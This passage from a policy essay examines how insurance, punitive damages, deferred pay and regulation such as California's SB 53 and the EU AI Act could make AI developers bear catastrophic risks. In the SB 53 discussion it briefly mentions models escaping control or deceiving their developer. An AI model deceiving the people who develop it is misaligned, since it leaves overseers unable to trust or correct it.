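Insurers have been withdrawing from AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policies for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes a business's general liability cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation (National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*). By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states (Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*). State regulators reportedly approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI (CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*).

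These figures count filings for permission to use exclusions, not policies that contain them. AIG, one of the large insurers that filed, told a regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. The law firm Jones Day points out in *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) that ordinary policies still cover many losses that involve AI, such as a crash by a self-driving car.

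Insurers' main fear is that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. AI Central quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. Insurers normally rely on most customers having a good year to cover the few who have a bad one, and this fails if all the customers use the same model. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified five ways AI losses could build up across types of insurance.

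CSIS argues that most American businesses cannot do what they cannot insure, so the exclusions work as a kind of regulation. But RAND describes the same businesses as adopting AI rapidly, which suggests that many are going ahead uninsured. The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI rather than the companies that develop it. They may make those businesses more careful, but they also remove an insurer that might have inspected how the businesses use AI.

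New insurance policies written for AI also have gaps. Bloomberg Law found that some cover only a particular model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Both kinds of policy could fail to cover harm from an agent that does something nobody intended.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes that governments require the leading AI developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against a short list of catastrophes. Developers could not use insurance companies they own themselves, and the hope is that they would form a mutual insurer, as American nuclear operators did. At a premium of 10 percent, this insurance would cost $200 million a year, little more than one day's revenue for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026.

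Anthropic could pay a $2 billion claim from its cash reserves. For a company of this size, the main benefit of an insurance requirement would be regular inspection by an outsider with money at stake. A small developer might need the insurance to pay such a claim. The requirement would also have to specify occurrence policies, because claims-made policies, which cover only claims made during the policy period, give the insurer no reason to care about slow harms.

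Nuclear insurance is an encouraging but ambiguous precedent. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers the industry's liability to the public, employs engineers, inspects plants and charges safer ones less. Yet the operators were already insured when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. Since 1975 they had also been required to share the cost of any large accident, but they would pay only after it happened. They began to inspect each other seriously only after Three Mile Island, when they also formed a mutual insurer that charged premiums in advance. The paper treats this as evidence that paying in advance makes operators take safety more seriously, but the accident itself could equally explain the change.

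### Damages for harms that usually escape notice

When a firm usually escapes paying for the harm it causes, courts can restore its incentives by dividing damages by its chance of paying. *Punitive Damages* (1998), by Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, sets out this rule. The chemical firm had a 55 percent chance of surviving and then a one-in-four chance of being held liable, so the rule would multiply its damages by 1 / (0.55 × 0.25), or about seven.

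Shapira and Zingales give three reasons to doubt that this would have stopped a company like DuPont. Larger penalties give a company more reason to hide evidence. Juries rarely use the formula, and in the PFOA trials the victims' only expert on punitive damages testified about how much DuPont made per minute. A judgment-proof company would ignore the increase.

Shapira and Zingales would rather increase the chance that someone discovers the harm than increase the damages. Doubling that chance raises the expected bill as much as doubling the damages, but it doesn't require the defendant to have more money, and the company may have to pay sooner. Under the US False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money, 15 percent according to the article. Shapira and Zingales would extend these rewards to pollution cases. Many DuPont employees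 knew about PFOA, and one later admitted that he had kept quiet to protect his pay. They would also tax settlements that keep evidence secret, and would let courts order companies to fund independent research into the risks they create.

A harm that would destroy the courts or bankrupt every possible defendant needs a different approach, because no defendant would ever pay the multiplied damages. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposed that when an AI system causes a smaller accident, courts add punitive damages for the uninsurable catastrophe that the same conduct risked.

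Suppose that releasing a model with a certain flaw creates a 10 percent chance of a $100 million accident and a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion. If the accident happens, the court adds punitive damages of

$1 billion / 0.10 = $10 billion

Before release, the developer expects to pay 10 percent of this, or $1 billion, so it counts the catastrophe in full. Weil's proposal also shortens the delay before the developer pays, because the accident may happen years before any catastrophe could.

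Weil would also require developers to carry insurance so that they could pay the damages. The proposal works only if the small accident and the catastrophe have a common cause, so that preventing one helps to prevent the other. It does nothing about a catastrophe that comes without warning. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and experts would give them very different figures. The punitive damages in this example are 100 times the ordinary damages, but in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court indicated that awards of ten times or more would rarely be constitutional.

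### Pay that managers can lose

A company can hold back part of a manager's bonus for several years (*deferred pay*) or demand it back later (a *clawback*). Either gives the manager a personal reason to care about what happens after she leaves.

Banking shows why this might be needed. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and the top five at Lehman Brothers took out about $1 billion. Both banks collapsed in 2008, and the executives kept the money.

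But making managers hold shares for longer may not be enough. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, 2011) found that banks whose chief executives' interests were closer to shareholders' did no better in the crisis, and perhaps worse. The executives had not sold their shares beforehand and lost large sums. They may have misjudged the risk, or shareholders may have wanted them to take it because others would bear part of the loss.

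Pay that resembles a debt, such as a pension the firm might fail to pay, looks more promising because it gives managers a strong reason to keep the firm solvent. Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal found in *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance During the Crisis* (2015) that banks whose chief executives held more of this kind of pay relative to shares had a lower risk of default and performed better. But cautious people may prefer both pensions and cautious banks, so the pay may not be the cause.

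None of these arrangements lasts for thirty years. After the financial crisis, British regulators made banks defer senior managers' bonuses for at least seven years, but in 2025 they shortened this to four. American listed companies must recover some bonuses from the previous three years if their accounts were wrong, but not if their products hurt someone. A seven-year deferral would have been too short to influence DuPont's executives in 1984. It would work much better for harm caused by AI agents, because most of the 2026 break-ins with known dates became public within four months. A board could write such a deferral into an executive's contract now, provided that the terms made harm to outsiders a reason to withhold the bonus and did not depend only on the share price.

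Directors may also be held liable for failing to ask about serious risks to the business. Delaware law requires them to monitor such risks, and courts there have begun to enforce this duty more strictly. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, shareholders obtained 44,000 internal documents about how the company had handled safety. Shapira and Zingales think this would make it harder for directors to remain ignorant of a problem like PFOA. But only shareholders can bring these cases, and in 2025 Delaware restricted their access to company records.

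### Rules that apply before the harm

Regulators can penalise a firm for taking a risk, whether or not harm follows. They could fine the factory in the year it fails to line its pond, while it still exists, can afford the fine and is easy to identify.

Such a penalty can be small compared with the damages needed for the same effect. The chemical firm that discounts at 12 percent would save about $16 million, by its own reckoning, if it spent $5.1 million on prevention instead of the right amount, $30.3 million. An expected fine of just over $16 million this year would therefore be enough to make it spend the right amount. If inspectors caught half of all offenders, the fine would need to be about $32 million. To get the same result from interest on damages, the firm would have to owe $12.3 billion in year 30.

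Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identified four considerations.

1. **Knowledge.** If firms know more than regulators about the risk and the cost of reducing it, liability is better because it leaves the choice to them.
2. **Ability to pay.** If the harm could exceed a firm's assets, regulation is better.
3. **Chance of escaping a lawsuit.** If victims are unlikely to sue successfully, regulation is better.
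4. **Administrative cost.** Liability is usually cheaper, because courts act only when harm occurs, whereas regulators must supervise everyone.

Delay strengthens the case for regulation because it makes firms more likely to escape suit or to be unable to pay for the harm they cause. It may also reduce firms' advantage in knowledge, since a company with no experience of a harm may understand it no better than a regulator does. Shavell concluded that society should generally use both liability and regulation. Regulation can set a minimum that even insolvent firms must meet, while liability encourages firms to take further precautions that only they know about.

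The first consideration is the hardest to satisfy for AI because much of the expertise is inside the companies and nobody can say how much testing is enough. Recent laws therefore mostly require developers to write down their own precautions, follow them, and report what goes wrong.

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fall on developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report dangers but does not reward them.

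SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law also defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model generally counts only if someone is killed or injured, though some cases of a model deceiving its developer also count. A break-in like the one at the Australian Medicare portal might not qualify.

The EU's AI Act has larger penalties. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce any risks serious enough to affect society as a whole, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue would be about $2 billion. A fine that large could easily change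 a company's decision about testing, if the Commission were willing to impose it.

Neither law tells developers how safe a model must be before release. Shapira and Zingales would make the burden of proof depend on whether the harm can be undone. Chemicals that break down could stay on the market until someone showed they were harmful, but a company would have to prove that a persistent chemical was safe before using it. By the same reasoning, a developer should face a stricter test before publishing a model's weights than before offering a model that it can withdraw. This is hard to carry out, as their own example of PFAS shows. Europe has stricter rules on chemicals than the United States but still has not controlled PFAS effectively, partly because of industry lobbying.

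### Are governments any more patient?

All of these tools depend on governments, which may also be short-sighted. A politician who funds prevention may leave office long before anyone benefits.

Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared federal spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. In line with these incentives, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief between 1985 and 2004 and only $195 million a year on preparation.

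Impatience may not be the only reason voters fail to reward prevention. Sean Gailmard and John Patty showed in *Preventing Prevention* (2019) that sensible voters may refuse to reward it if they cannot tell useful projects from wasteful ones. Voters can see that a sandbag delivered after a flood is useful, but they may not know whether a flood wall is needed or is a favour to a builder. If this is the explanation, independent audits and published test results could make prevention more popular by helping voters judge which projects are useful.

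Safety rules also differ from disaster preparation in who pays. When a government builds a flood wall, it spends money it could have used for something voters would notice. A rule that makes AI developers test their models costs the government little, because the developers pay for the testing. Most voters won't notice that cost, but the companies will, and they have more reason to lobby against the rule than any single voter has to defend it.

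Governments have sometimes acted decades before a harm, as they did with CFCs. In that case, though, they had unusually good evidence, and the largest producer had a chance to profit from substitutes.

A law can also outlast the politicians who pass it. Once in force, a 25-year deadline or an insurance requirement affects firms every year without a new decision. But a later government can undo such rules. Britain's seven-year deferral of bankers' bonuses lasted about a decade, and the 2 percent discount rate the United States adopted for regulations in 2023 lasted less than two years.
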